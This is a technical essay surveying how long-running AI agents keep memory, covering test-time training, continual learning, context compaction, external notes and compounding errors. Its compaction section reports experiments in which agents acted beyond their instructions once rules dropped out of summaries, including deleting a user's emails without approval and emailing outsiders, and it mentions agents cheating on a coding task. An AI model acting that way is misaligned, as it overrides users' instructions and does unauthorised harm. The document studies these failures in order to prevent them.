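An agent may not need to remember its past word for word. It can safely store two histories as the same state if it should act the same way after either one, whatever happens next. The memory a job requires then depends on how many groups of histories require different behaviour. In some jobs this number stays fixed however long the agent runs, and in others it keeps growing.

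A thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21 needs only one bit of memory, however long it runs. That bit records whether the heating is already on, which determines what the thermostat does between those temperatures.

A shopkeeper needs to remember more, but most new information replaces something older. A thousand products with a price, a stock level and a supplier code, at 32 bits each, take 12 KB. The shopkeeper can reduce past sales to totals, but must keep individual records of open orders, debts and warranties for as long as they remain valid. If warranties end after two years and the law requires invoices for ten, the memory levels off at about ten years of records, provided the shop doesn't grow or make promises with no end date.

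The amount a researcher needs to remember can grow without limit. An odd reading from March may become important in November, when a colleague proposes a theory that predicts it. Nobody could have known in March which detail to keep. The researcher can keep only what seems promising, as people do, but then won't be able to answer some later questions.

Jelassi and colleagues ran a small experiment that separates these cases. A model had to find a short sequence in a longer input and report what followed it. When the short sequence came first, the fixed-state models worked perfectly even on inputs longer than any in training, because they could ignore everything that didn't match. When it came last, they did poorly beyond their training length, because they would have had to store the whole input. Likewise, the system watching a car park could answer the question about the van if someone asked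 it in the morning instead of the evening.

A fixed-size state may be enough for an agent that has one stable job and faces questions known in advance. It is a poor fit for an assistant whose owner thinks up new tasks every week. Even the agent with a stable job has to learn in training which details to keep, and it might not learn this even if the amount of memory it needs is bounded.

### Making the state a set of weights

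In test-time training, the state is itself a small neural network, and the model updates it by training it on the incoming text. Researchers call the changing parameters fast weights. The ordinary, unchanging ones are slow weights. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) gives the usual rule:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the error

The error measures how badly the small network predicts a token's value from its key. The gradient gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so subtracting it improves the prediction. Later, the model feeds a query into the network and gets back an approximation of the value. If the network is a single grid of numbers and the error is the squared difference, one gradient step subtracts part of the old value stored under the key and adds part of the new one. This is the same erase-and-write step that Kimi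 Delta Attention uses. A deeper network can store more complicated relationships but requires more computation.

*Titans* (2025) combines a long-term memory of this kind with attention over a limited window and a set of fixed parameters that encode knowledge of the task. Surprising input, which the memory predicts badly, changes it more. The paper claims that the design scales beyond two million tokens, which is about 11 hours at 50 tokens a second. *Titans Revisited* (2025) describes an independent attempt to rebuild it. The original paper came without code and left several design choices open, which made the results hard to reproduce.

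A related proposal, *Nested Learning* (2025), uses several levels of memory that change at different speeds. Fast levels can follow the current text while slow ones preserve older knowledge. Its model, Hope, was tested on language modelling, long-context understanding and continual learning.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, drop the separate memory and train part of the language model itself. Their model works as follows:

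1. It reads text with attention over a sliding window of 8,000 tokens.
2. At each token, it compares its prediction with the token that actually comes next, as in ordinary training.
3. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes one gradient step on these errors. The step changes only certain layers in the last quarter of the network.
4. It continues with the updated weights. When it generates text, it also trains on its own output, once it has written another 1,000 tokens.

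Each changing block also has a layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in its original training. That training also prepares the model for later updates. The model adapts to each training text as if it were new input, and training then adjusts the starting weights so that the adapted model predicts better.

At 3 billion parameters and with inputs of 128,000 tokens, the longest tested, this model predicted text slightly better than one with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it was worse than full attention at recalling a single pass key hidden in the text. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, a relative of Kimi Delta Attention, fell behind full attention in predicting text as the context grew. The table shows the share of pass keys recalled correctly. The bottom row is the calculated share of the text that fits in an 8,000-token window.

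| Design | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Mamba 2 with sliding window | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Gated DeltaNet with sliding window | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| End-to-end test-time training | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Window as a share of the text | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

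The three designs with a fixed state score almost exactly what a model would get if it found every key inside the window and none outside it, so the state seems to have contributed nothing. A likely reason is that the model learns to keep what helps it predict the text that follows, and a random key in an unrelated text doesn't help. Tandon and colleagues compare their method to human learning, in which someone keeps the intuition from a lecture and forgets the words. Lack of space is an unlikely reason, because even the version with 760 million parameters has 88 million changing weights, which at 16 bits each could in principle hold more than 80 million random tokens.

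Test-time training might therefore teach an agent the style of a codebase or the habits of a customer, but the agent can't yet rely on the updated weights to recall an account number. The longest test also covers only about 43 minutes of text at 50 tokens a second.

Work in 2026 has mostly tried to make these memories hold more and fit existing models. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) lets all layers read and write one shared memory, whereas earlier designs gave each layer its own. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) trains the fast weights to predict the model's own internal representation at the next position. *Titan-Llama* (2026) adds a memory module to already trained models, which would spare developers the expense of starting over. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) controls erasing and writing separately. *Double-Take* (October 2026) still observes that recall doesn't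 automatically grow with context in models that compress it, and studies which relationships a memory should retain as more text comes in. These methods could make a fixed-size memory more useful, but they don't change its capacity limit.

### Learning that lasts

The fast weights of Tandon and colleagues reset to the same values for each new text. Continual learning is more ambitious because a deployed model keeps the changes to its weights and builds on them from one task to the next, for months or years. Two problems make this difficult.

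Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge or skills when a model learns something new. A gradient step changes whatever weights reduce the current error, including weights that an earlier skill depends on, and nothing in the current data penalises the damage. An agent that spends a year processing Spanish invoices might get steadily better at them but lose its ability to read German contracts, with no sign of the loss until one arrived.

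Loss of plasticity means that a network gradually gets worse at learning new things. The best-known evidence comes from Dohare and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2024. In their earlier preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), they trained networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks in sequence and found that the loss can be severe. A trial of a few dozen tasks could miss it, which makes it harder to certify an agent for endless use.

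Reducing a network's loss of plasticity, its ability to learn, may not prevent interference. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that agents trained by reward with two standard methods lost plasticity. Replacing the non-linear function that the artificial neurons apply to their input reduced the loss, but new learning still interfered with old. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) provides evidence that networks without such functions don't lose plasticity. These networks can learn only simple, linear representations, though, so the researchers look for a mixture of linear and non-linear functions that keeps a network trainable and still lets it do difficult work.

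These experiments used image classifiers and reward-trained agents, which differ a lot from the large language models of 2026. A language model starts with much broader knowledge, and an operator might change only a small part of it. It is an open question whether these differences would prevent either problem over years of updates.

### Does lasting autonomy need weight updates?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks an agent must learn on the job. In a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that his video editors come to understand his taste and audience over many months. A language model may do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, he said, but he has no lasting way to help it improve. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton, a co-author of the plasticity research,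 expect the most capable agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own interaction with the world, because human data can't teach them what humans don't know.

Amodei replied that much of what people call learning on the job can happen within the context window. A new programmer may need six months to understand a codebase, whereas a model reads it and starts work. He described learning in context as somewhat weaker and shorter-lived than human learning, but said a million tokens can correspond to days of human learning. He therefore thought broad training and long contexts might be enough for most economic purposes. He didn't dismiss weight updates, and said Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

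Patel answered that programming is a special case because the codebase is already an external memory, whereas an editor's sense of what an audience likes isn't in any file. That is probably the strongest point on his side, though it's unclear how much of such knowledge an agent could write down.

Patel and Amodei also disagreed about how far context can grow. According to TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), Patel argued in July 2025 that going from 2 million to 1 billion tokens was economically implausible without a new architecture, because of the cost of attention. New architectures have since weakened this argument. At the 890 bytes per token of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a billion tokens would take 890 GB, which is a lot for one agent but not absurd. Amodei called longer contexts an engineering problem, but nine months later, in November 2026, the leading models still had windows of about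 a million tokens.

Suppose an employee reads 40,000 tokens of text each working day. Over six months, that comes to about 5 million tokens, five times the current context window. At the prices listed in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), processing that much text would cost $15, or $1.50 if the provider still had the results of an earlier read stored. An agent that made a thousand calls a day with all of it in context would cost at least $1,500 a day to run. Training the model's weights on the material or condensing it into notes would avoid most of that cost.

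The evidence from 2026 favours fixed weights for jobs that last hours or days. Moonshot AI says K3 designed and verified a small chip in a single 48-hour autonomous run, though this is the company's own account of one success. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, K3 scored 91.2% when the harness condensed its context at 300,000 tokens and 90.4% with the full million-token window and no condensing. We can't tell from either result whether an agent would keep improving over six months, and the experiments with test-time training are far too short to settle the question.

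The two approaches can also support each other. In *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan suggests that a model that can infer its current task from the context can direct its weight updates more precisely, and so damage other skills less. Jessy Lin is a founder of Engram, a start-up whose models are meant to be "always training". In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Lin argues that models' usefulness is now limited mainly by their understanding of new and changing circumstances rather than by raw intelligence. Engram's business depends on that being true, but the claim is compatible with using notes for exact facts and weights for skills. Given the pass-key results, an agent with changing weights would still need a record outside its weights.

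Fixed weights also become outdated over years of operation. The model's general knowledge stops at the end of its training, so the agent has to look up or reread everything that has changed since. In practice, its developer trains a successor and the operator switches to it, so the system still depends on people. An agent that updates its own weights could do without these replacements, but its developer would have tested only the version before the updates. Chan warns that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single, unchanging model. Someone would have to repeat the tests as the weights change, or the agent would need a reliable way to test itself.

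## Memory kept outside the model: summaries, notes and retrieval

Today's agents outlast their context windows through compaction and through files or databases outside the model, where they can look information up later.

MemGPT, an early example from 2023, borrows its design from operating systems. An operating system lets programs use more memory than a computer's fast memory can hold by moving blocks of data, called pages, to disk and fetching them back when a program needs them. In MemGPT, the context window corresponds to the fast memory and an external store to the disk. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes MemGPT as a virtual memory hierarchy with explicit read and write operations.

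The comparison fails in a way that matters for long runs. When a program needs a page that is on the disk, the hardware detects this automatically, but a language model gets no such signal when it needs a stored note. If nothing in its context indicates that a relevant note exists, the model won't look for it.

### One cycle, step by step

Suppose an agent has a million-token window and each turn adds 5,000 tokens. A typical cycle goes like this:

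1. The window fills. The harness counts the tokens after each turn and acts at a threshold, usually 90–95% of the window according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. At 90%, this takes 180 turns.
2. The harness clears old tool output. In a version that Salle and colleagues built into OpenCode, an open-source harness, it keeps the last turn and about 40,000 tokens of recent output, and replaces older output with a placeholder. The tool's name and arguments stay, so the agent can see that it read a certain file and can read it again.
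3. If that doesn't free enough space, the harness asks the model to summarise the work so far. It then opens a fresh context with the summary and a request to continue.
4. The harness re-inserts the original instructions. OpenCode does this only for the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. A rule from the user, or from a document the agent read, survives only if the summary repeats it or the harness has kept a separate copy.
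5. The agent saves notes, decisions and a task list to files. It has to do this while it works, because a detail that is in neither the files nor the summary is gone after compaction.
6. A new session, after a crash or a planned restart, reads the files. It usually starts with a short index or progress file that shows what to open next.

If the fresh context starts at 20,000 tokens, the next compaction comes 176 turns later. At 1,000 turns a day, an agent compacts its context five or six times.

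*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes summarising as the default in the programming tools Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google). Anthropic also offers developers separate functions for summarising and for clearing old tool results, and has reported that clearing alone improved performance on an internal search evaluation by 29%. Helwig's *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) notes that Anthropic's 2025 guide to long-running harnesses recommends files that carry over between sessions. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex shows users a warning after a compaction that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

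Compaction can also make a run more expensive. Providers can reuse the key-value cache when a call begins with the same text as an earlier one, but compaction rewrites the history, so the text no longer matches. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data agents, found that runs with compaction made 1.7 to 3.1 times as many calls. With compaction, GPT-5.4 gained 6.4 points on one test, but weaker agents got stuck more often. Among those that tended to stop early, the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23%.

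### Sub-agents, recursive calls and trained selectors

A harness can also slow the growth of the main agent's context by giving parts of the job to sub-agents. Each sub-agent starts with an empty context, does its part and returns a short report. If it reads 200,000 tokens and returns a 1,000-token report, the main agent's context grows by only 1,000 tokens. The main agent's window still fills eventually, and the report is a summary that may omit something.

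Each sub-agent also needs the rules that apply to its part of the work. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, studied a similar problem by splitting 200 sets of instructions for coding agents into smaller parts. Splitting by length separated at least one rule from material it governed in 93% of the sets, compared with 40% when splitting by topic. Copying each rule into every part where it applied prevented the problem and added 14.5% to the length on average.

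Recursive language models, a 2025 proposal, store a long input as a variable in a programming environment instead of putting it in the model's context. The model writes code to inspect the input and calls itself on selected parts. To search ten million tokens of server logs, for instance, it could split them into 100 pieces, ask the same question about each and combine the answers.

This helps most where the answer depends on nearly all of the input. Salle and colleagues cite a result for an agent using GPT-5 and compaction, which scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, a web research test, but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where almost every line matters. Recursive language models outperformed the compaction agent. However, these tests supply the long input at the start, while a long-running agent produces much of its own history.

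Developers also train models to manage context. MemAgent learns by trial and reward to keep notes of a fixed length while it reads. ReSum uses a specially trained summariser and trains the agent to continue from its summaries. In Context-Folding, the agent branches off to do a subtask, then condenses the steps into a short result. OpenAI has described compaction as part of the training of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as has Cursor, a maker of programming tools, for its model Composer.

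*CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agent's model unchanged and trains a small separate model to choose which older tool output the agent sees. The agent maintains a short record of finished work, open obligations and the next operation. At each step it receives this record, its most recent interactions and the selected fragments of older tool output, word for word. The selector, which has 0.6 billion parameters, scores each stored fragment for relevance and for the probability that the next action will use it. Fragments it leaves out stay in the archive and can be selected later. In one example, an agent finds its coworkers' account records at step 9 and needs them again at step 33 to send payments.

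The researchers trained the selector on successful runs, treating a fragment as a good choice if the agent later used it. They tested it with three agent models on 303 tasks in apps, office work and customer support. Average success was 75.7% with the selector, compared with 62.4% when the agent saw its full history and 69.0% for the best competing method.

But each of the three benchmarks had its own selector, trained on similar tasks, so an agent with unpredictable work might gain less. The selector would also need more compute as the year went on, because it scores all the older fragments at every step. A large archive would need a search that uses less compute to narrow down the fragments first.

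### What a summary leaves out

A summary has the same basic limit as a fixed-size state because, as *KVMem* (2026) points out, two different histories can produce the same summary. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), compression first discards specific numbers, edge cases and exceptions to general rules.

Even so, compaction often has little effect on test scores. Salle and colleagues gave agents three kinds of work that take hours: reproducing a research paper, rebuilding a program without its source code, and training a small language model. They forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. Lowering the threshold had no measurable effect on the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but the older GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the paper task fell from about 0.60 to 0.38.

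Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores partly to the tests, in which the goal stays the same and the agent's work is saved on disk. The agent can therefore reread its files to recover most of what the summary omitted. Their sample was small, with two runs per setting on a few tasks from each test.

They also tried saving the full history to a file before each compaction, so that in principle the agent could recover everything. Scores didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell further, to about 0.24. A possible explanation, from *CliffCompaction* (2026), is that the model treats a mostly correct summary as complete and doesn't go back to the original documents. The paper's design instead keeps the user's instructions and the model's own text word for word for two compaction windows, then discards them completely.

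The summaries preserved rules less well than progress. The program task prohibited copying the original, using the internet and building on the original's code. The summarising prompt included an instruction to keep constraints, but the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per compaction, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The missing rules don't explain why agents cheated on this task, since the cheating began before the first compaction.

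Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real programming sessions with users. The next summary kept 81% of the users' 269 instructions. It omitted 6.2% of those about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can recover a required feature from the half-built program, but the program may not show that the user said not to touch a certain folder.

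### The arithmetic of repeated summaries

If each compaction keeps a rule with probability 0.99, the rule survives n compactions with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.90 after 10 compactions, 0.50 after 69, 0.37 after 100 and less than 0.01 after 500. The agent in the example above, which takes 1,000 turns a day, would reach 100 compactions in about 18 days and 500 in about three months.

The calculation assumes that the probability is the same each time, that the compactions are independent, and that a lost rule never comes back. But a model may keep some rules more reliably than others, and an agent may restate a rule while it works. The calculation also treats a rule as either present or absent, although compaction could weaken "never email anyone outside the company" to "be careful with external email".

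Re-inserting the rule from a protected file prevents this decay. If re-insertion also fails 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 sessions lacks the rule is 63%, the same as the chance that the chain of summaries has lost it by the end. But each failure lasts only one session, because the next session starts again from the original. This assumes nobody damages the file and the agent can't rewrite it.

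Experiments have found survival rates far below 0.99. Zerhoudi and colleagues took the instruction files of 20 coding agents and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compress each to half its length five times in a row, with instructions to keep every safety rule word for word. After one round 53% of the rules remained, and after five rounds 10%. The later rounds kept about 66% of the remaining rules on average, which fits the idea that some rules are easier to keep.

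However, the test was severe, because five halvings leave about 3% of the text. The researchers also truncated any output that was too long before scoring it, which may have removed some rules.

### What agents do when a rule disappears

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents break the missing rules. Each of nine scenarios began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, followed by routine work and then a request for something the rule forbade. Seven models ran each scenario three times per condition, for 1,323 runs in all. No model broke a rule with the full history in context. Models broke the rule in 30% of runs after one compaction, and in 47% of runs when they had never seen it.

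In a wider set of compacted runs, some with deliberate interference, agents never broke a rule that had survived in the summary, but they broke it in 38% of the runs where it had been lost. Violations of an organisation's own rules increased the most after compaction, by 50 percentage points, compared with only 6 points for acts that many models refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. In another test, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

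Violations depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. Across three acting models, violation rates were 7–13% when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries and 33–93% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. An operator could therefore reduce the risk by changing only the summariser. Allowing longer summaries also helps. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%.

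Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. They ran 100 sessions and compacted each at 100,000 tokens. They then told the agent, in a scripted message, to carry on, without authorising any deletion. The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but deleted some in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the instruction was missing from the summary.

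They then placed 15 different instructions in long contexts, and the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. But for records of an agent using tools, the summaries kept about 90% of the instructions when the context was 10,000 tokens long, and fewer as it grew.

The table shows how many rules or instructions survived one compaction in each experiment.

| Experiment | What the summary had to keep | Survived |
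|---|---|---|
| Salle and colleagues, real sessions | Users' instructions to coding agents | 81% |
| Salle and colleagues, program task | Three rules in the task description | 69% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Safety rules in instruction files | 53% |
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | One instruction to wait for approval | 25% |
| Chen, sample of 81 runs | One rule before routine work | 22% |
| Wang and colleagues, long contexts | One instruction in about 100,000 tokens | 17% |

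Part of the spread probably comes from the experimental design. Wang and colleagues made some of their contexts by joining unrelated conversations, so little in the text indicated that an instruction in the first one still applied in the last. The parts of a real session are usually related. None of these figures is therefore a general survival rate for instructions, but all are low enough that an operator shouldn't rely on the summary to preserve an important rule.

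Re-inserting rules works much better. In Chen's experiment, it brought violations back to 0% and added about 47 tokens per compaction. Wang and colleagues built a separate extractor that collects the user's instructions and appends them to the summary. It kept over 90% of the instructions. In the inbox experiment, however, restating the instruction after compaction only reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some summaries had changed the task to deleting spam, so the restated instruction may have contradicted the task description. A harness may therefore have to preserve the wording of the task as well as the rules.

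It also has to recognise rules that are phrased as facts, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin", which are harder to spot than "never prescribe penicillin". Zerhoudi and colleagues found that a language model recognised 62% of safety rules phrased as facts when asked to sort text by type, and 90% when asked whether removing the sentence could make some action unsafe. Their full method kept 96% of rules over five rounds of compaction, but that figure excludes rules that their classifier missed, which the method does not protect.

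### Eight months on one codebase

Helwig, an independent researcher, describes a much longer record. Since January 2026 he has developed a research program almost entirely through Claude Code, as one continuous line of work. By August the record had 633,446 lines. At ten tokens a line, that is over six million tokens, far more than any current window holds. Helwig set the direction and approved the work, so the project was not autonomous, but the agent had to carry knowledge across many sessions.

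He groups the memory failures into four kinds:

- Knowledge loss: after compaction the agent still knew the plan but no longer knew the reasons for it.
- Repeated work: three sessions in a row proposed building a subsystem that already existed. The relevant design documents were in the context each time.
- Context degradation: the memory system inserted so many irrelevant notes that readers learned to skip them.
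- Silent failure: part of the memory system stopped working while everyone continued to rely on it.

To limit knowledge loss, Helwig set up files of fixed principles, a running log for each area of work, and a short index that the agent reads after every compaction. He also added two files to keep the agent from repeating work: an inventory it must consult before proposing anything new, and a record of decisions and dead ends. The software proposed 340 entries for this record, and 106 passed review. The agent usually reviewed the entries, and Helwig checked its decisions in batches.

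To reduce noise, the software now searches the memory only when a message suggests an intention to build, investigate or decide something, and it inserts a note only if the note and the message share enough rare words. Previously, about four in five such messages triggered a warning, often of little use. During a ten-day trial, the software searched the memory for 14 of 68 messages and inserted a note for three. Helwig judged all three notes relevant, but two were for automatic messages that required no decision.

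To catch silent failures, every script in the memory system first records that it has started, and 11 checks run at the start of each session. Between 2 July and 30 August, the scripts ran 78,933 times and failed 85 times. All but one failure came in the first three weeks. The failures were ordinary software faults, such as text in the wrong encoding, database conflicts and stray control characters. Helwig fixed most of the causes, but four failures stopped for reasons he could not identify.

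The repairs also had drawbacks. On one day, the script that runs with each message took 11.3 seconds, over its limit of 3. The causes were a network setting and a health check that made the server load a model twice per message. Fixing both cut the time to 1.6 seconds. A backup model could never have worked because its vectors were the wrong length for the index, but each attempt to use it took about 18 seconds. Helwig didn't measure the extra tokens or the time people spent on reviews and maintenance, so we can't tell whether the system saved more resources than it used.

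A single project can show that this way of working is possible for eight months and which failures occurred, but not how common those failures are elsewhere or how much the memory system contributed. Helwig never ran the project without the memory system for comparison, and the models improved in the meantime. He and Claude built the system and judged its results, and detailed records cover only the last two months. The claim that no failure went unrecorded applies only to the kinds of failure that the checks can detect. Helwig has published a plan to switch off the inserted notes for 14 days and count how often the agent proposes something that already exists.

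The project crossed 90 session boundaries in those two months. If a rule had been kept only in summaries and had a 99% chance of surviving each boundary, it would have had a 40% chance of surviving all 90. Over a year at the same pace, the chance would be about 0.4%.

### Outdated and false notes

An agent can have the correct fact in its context and still act on an old one. Fan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 questions and all the evidence needed to answer them. It got 36 wrong, and judges from two model families agreed that in 16 of those it had used an outdated or incomplete version of the facts. Better retrieval couldn't have prevented these 16 errors, because the model already had the evidence.

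They then wrote 234 conversations, each spread over many sessions, about research, shopping or personal finance. In many, a fact changes, and sometimes a figure that depends on it has to change too. For example, a project may need more outside staff after the number of documents to label doubles. Even the long conversations had only about 7,000 to 15,000 tokens.

With the whole conversation in context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 15% of the 322 questions correctly. In 64% of cases it gave the wrong answer expected from a reader who hadn't kept track. The best model tested this way, GPT-5.4-Nano, got 28% right. Fan and colleagues designed the conversations as traps and used small or inexpensive models, with written reasoning off for DeepSeek, so these results don't measure error rates in ordinary work. They do show that an agent can fail to keep up to date even when its context window has plenty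 of room.

An agent can also reinforce its own false notes. Suppose it calls a supplier's server on Monday, gets no reply and writes "server down" in its notes. On Tuesday it reads the note, skips the call and writes "server still down". By Sunday the file has seven entries that look like seven observations, although the agent checked only once. Summaries can make this worse by leaving out that the entries all rest on one failed call. The repetition itself may also make the agent more likely to accept the error. In Fan and colleagues' tests, most memory systems almost never gave the right answer when a wrong value appeared more often or more prominently than the valid one.

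Recording each note's provenance, or source, helps a program tell when several notes repeat the same observation. If seven daily entries all trace back to Monday's call, the program can count them as one observation. StateMem, a memory system by Fan and colleagues, stores the source of each fact, marks facts as superseded when new ones replace them, and flags anything that depended on the old value. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 36% of the test questions correctly with StateMem, up from 15% without it. Marking superseded facts brought the largest gain. Flagging the dependent ones didn't help this model overall, partly because it cast doubt on some answers that were still right. Fan and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper bound because they built the system around the same kinds of error as the test.

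An expiry date forces the agent to check a note again, so if "server down" expires after a day, the agent has to call the server again. The right period depends on the note. A stock level may be out of date within an hour, but a ban on deleting customer records shouldn't lapse because it is old. If notes expire too soon, the agent keeps repeating work, and if they last too long, it acts on old information. Helwig handles this by ranking sources from most to least trusted: running code and live output, facts established in the current session, documents and stored memories, and what the model learned in training. The agent uses facts from the current session without checking them again, but has to verify an old document before acting on it.

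In an append-only log, the agent can add entries but can't change or delete earlier ones. A correction is a new entry that refers to the old one. If a summary turns out to be wrong, the agent or a person can rebuild it from the original entries, which is much harder when the information is in a fixed-size state or in the model's weights. Storage is hardly a constraint, since a year of text at 50 tokens a second and four bytes per token takes about 6.3 GB. Entries can still be false, though, and an agent that never doubts a summary has no reason to check it against the log, so someone has to schedule those checks in advance or the harness has to run them automatically.

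## How errors accumulate, and when they can be repaired

A well-known argument is that language models can't work for long because small errors compound. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made it in a debate at New York University in March 2023, with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the job, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. The same arithmetic applies to a rule that has to survive repeated compactions.

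Solving the formula for n gives the number of steps a model can complete at a chosen success rate s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error if its accuracy per step is 99%, 693 steps at 99.9%, and 6,931 at 99.99%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue optimistically that going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a trivial gain on a test of single steps but makes the achievable task ten times as long. The achievable length is still finite, though. At 99.99% accuracy and one step a minute, an agent would have an even chance of running for 4.8 days without an error.

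The argument assumes that errors are independent, that their rate stays constant, and that the model never repairs one. Real agents violate all three assumptions, sometimes for the worse.

### How earlier errors cause later ones

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of a constant error rate on a simple task. The model receives a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. In every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure must be in carrying out known steps. They tested open models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters and without written reasoning.

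Accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that, which doesn't fit a nearly perfect first turn.

Accuracy could have fallen because the context grew or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even after a fully correct history, so length caused some of the decline. It fell further as the share of errors increased, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that this effect comes from training models to produce the most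 likely continuation of a text, since a list of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after 100 correct turns, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

Written reasoning removed the effect. The Qwen3 models that reason before answering did equally well at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were right or all wrong. This may be because their training rewards solving the task, or because the software drops their old reasoning and they work out each turn afresh. Today's leading agents also reason before they act, so self-conditioning in this simple form may affect them less. But a hundred turns of addition is a narrow test. The researchers read recorded failures from three more realistic agent tests and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning, though they admit that such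 judgements are subjective.

Reasoning also let models do more steps in a single turn. Even DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers from the dictionary without it. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate per step were constant, GPT-5 would make roughly one error in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in 2,000.

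Models seem to need outside help to repair their errors. In a follow-up to his ledger experiment, Serval secretly added 10 to the model's running count at one step. The model carried on from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When the test software stated the last valid count before every later record, all 20 runs returned to the right number, usually at the next step. Chen and colleagues report that, in the wider literature, self-correction doesn't reliably improve a model's reasoning without outside evidence. Sinha and colleagues asked models to recheck their total in every turn. Gemma3 improved at first but then used up its context window, and the Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made mistakes in the recheck.

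### Time horizons and half-lives

The best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people as they attempt more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then has agents attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%.

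In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a simple explanation for the shape of this curve. He assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a human would take to do it. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Under this model, the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

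The measured 80% horizons are shorter than that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. METR's figures for GPT-5, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25.

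Ratios this low mean that agents fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a single half-life predicts. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls during a task. The evidence is a curve with one extra parameter, fitted by Hamilton:

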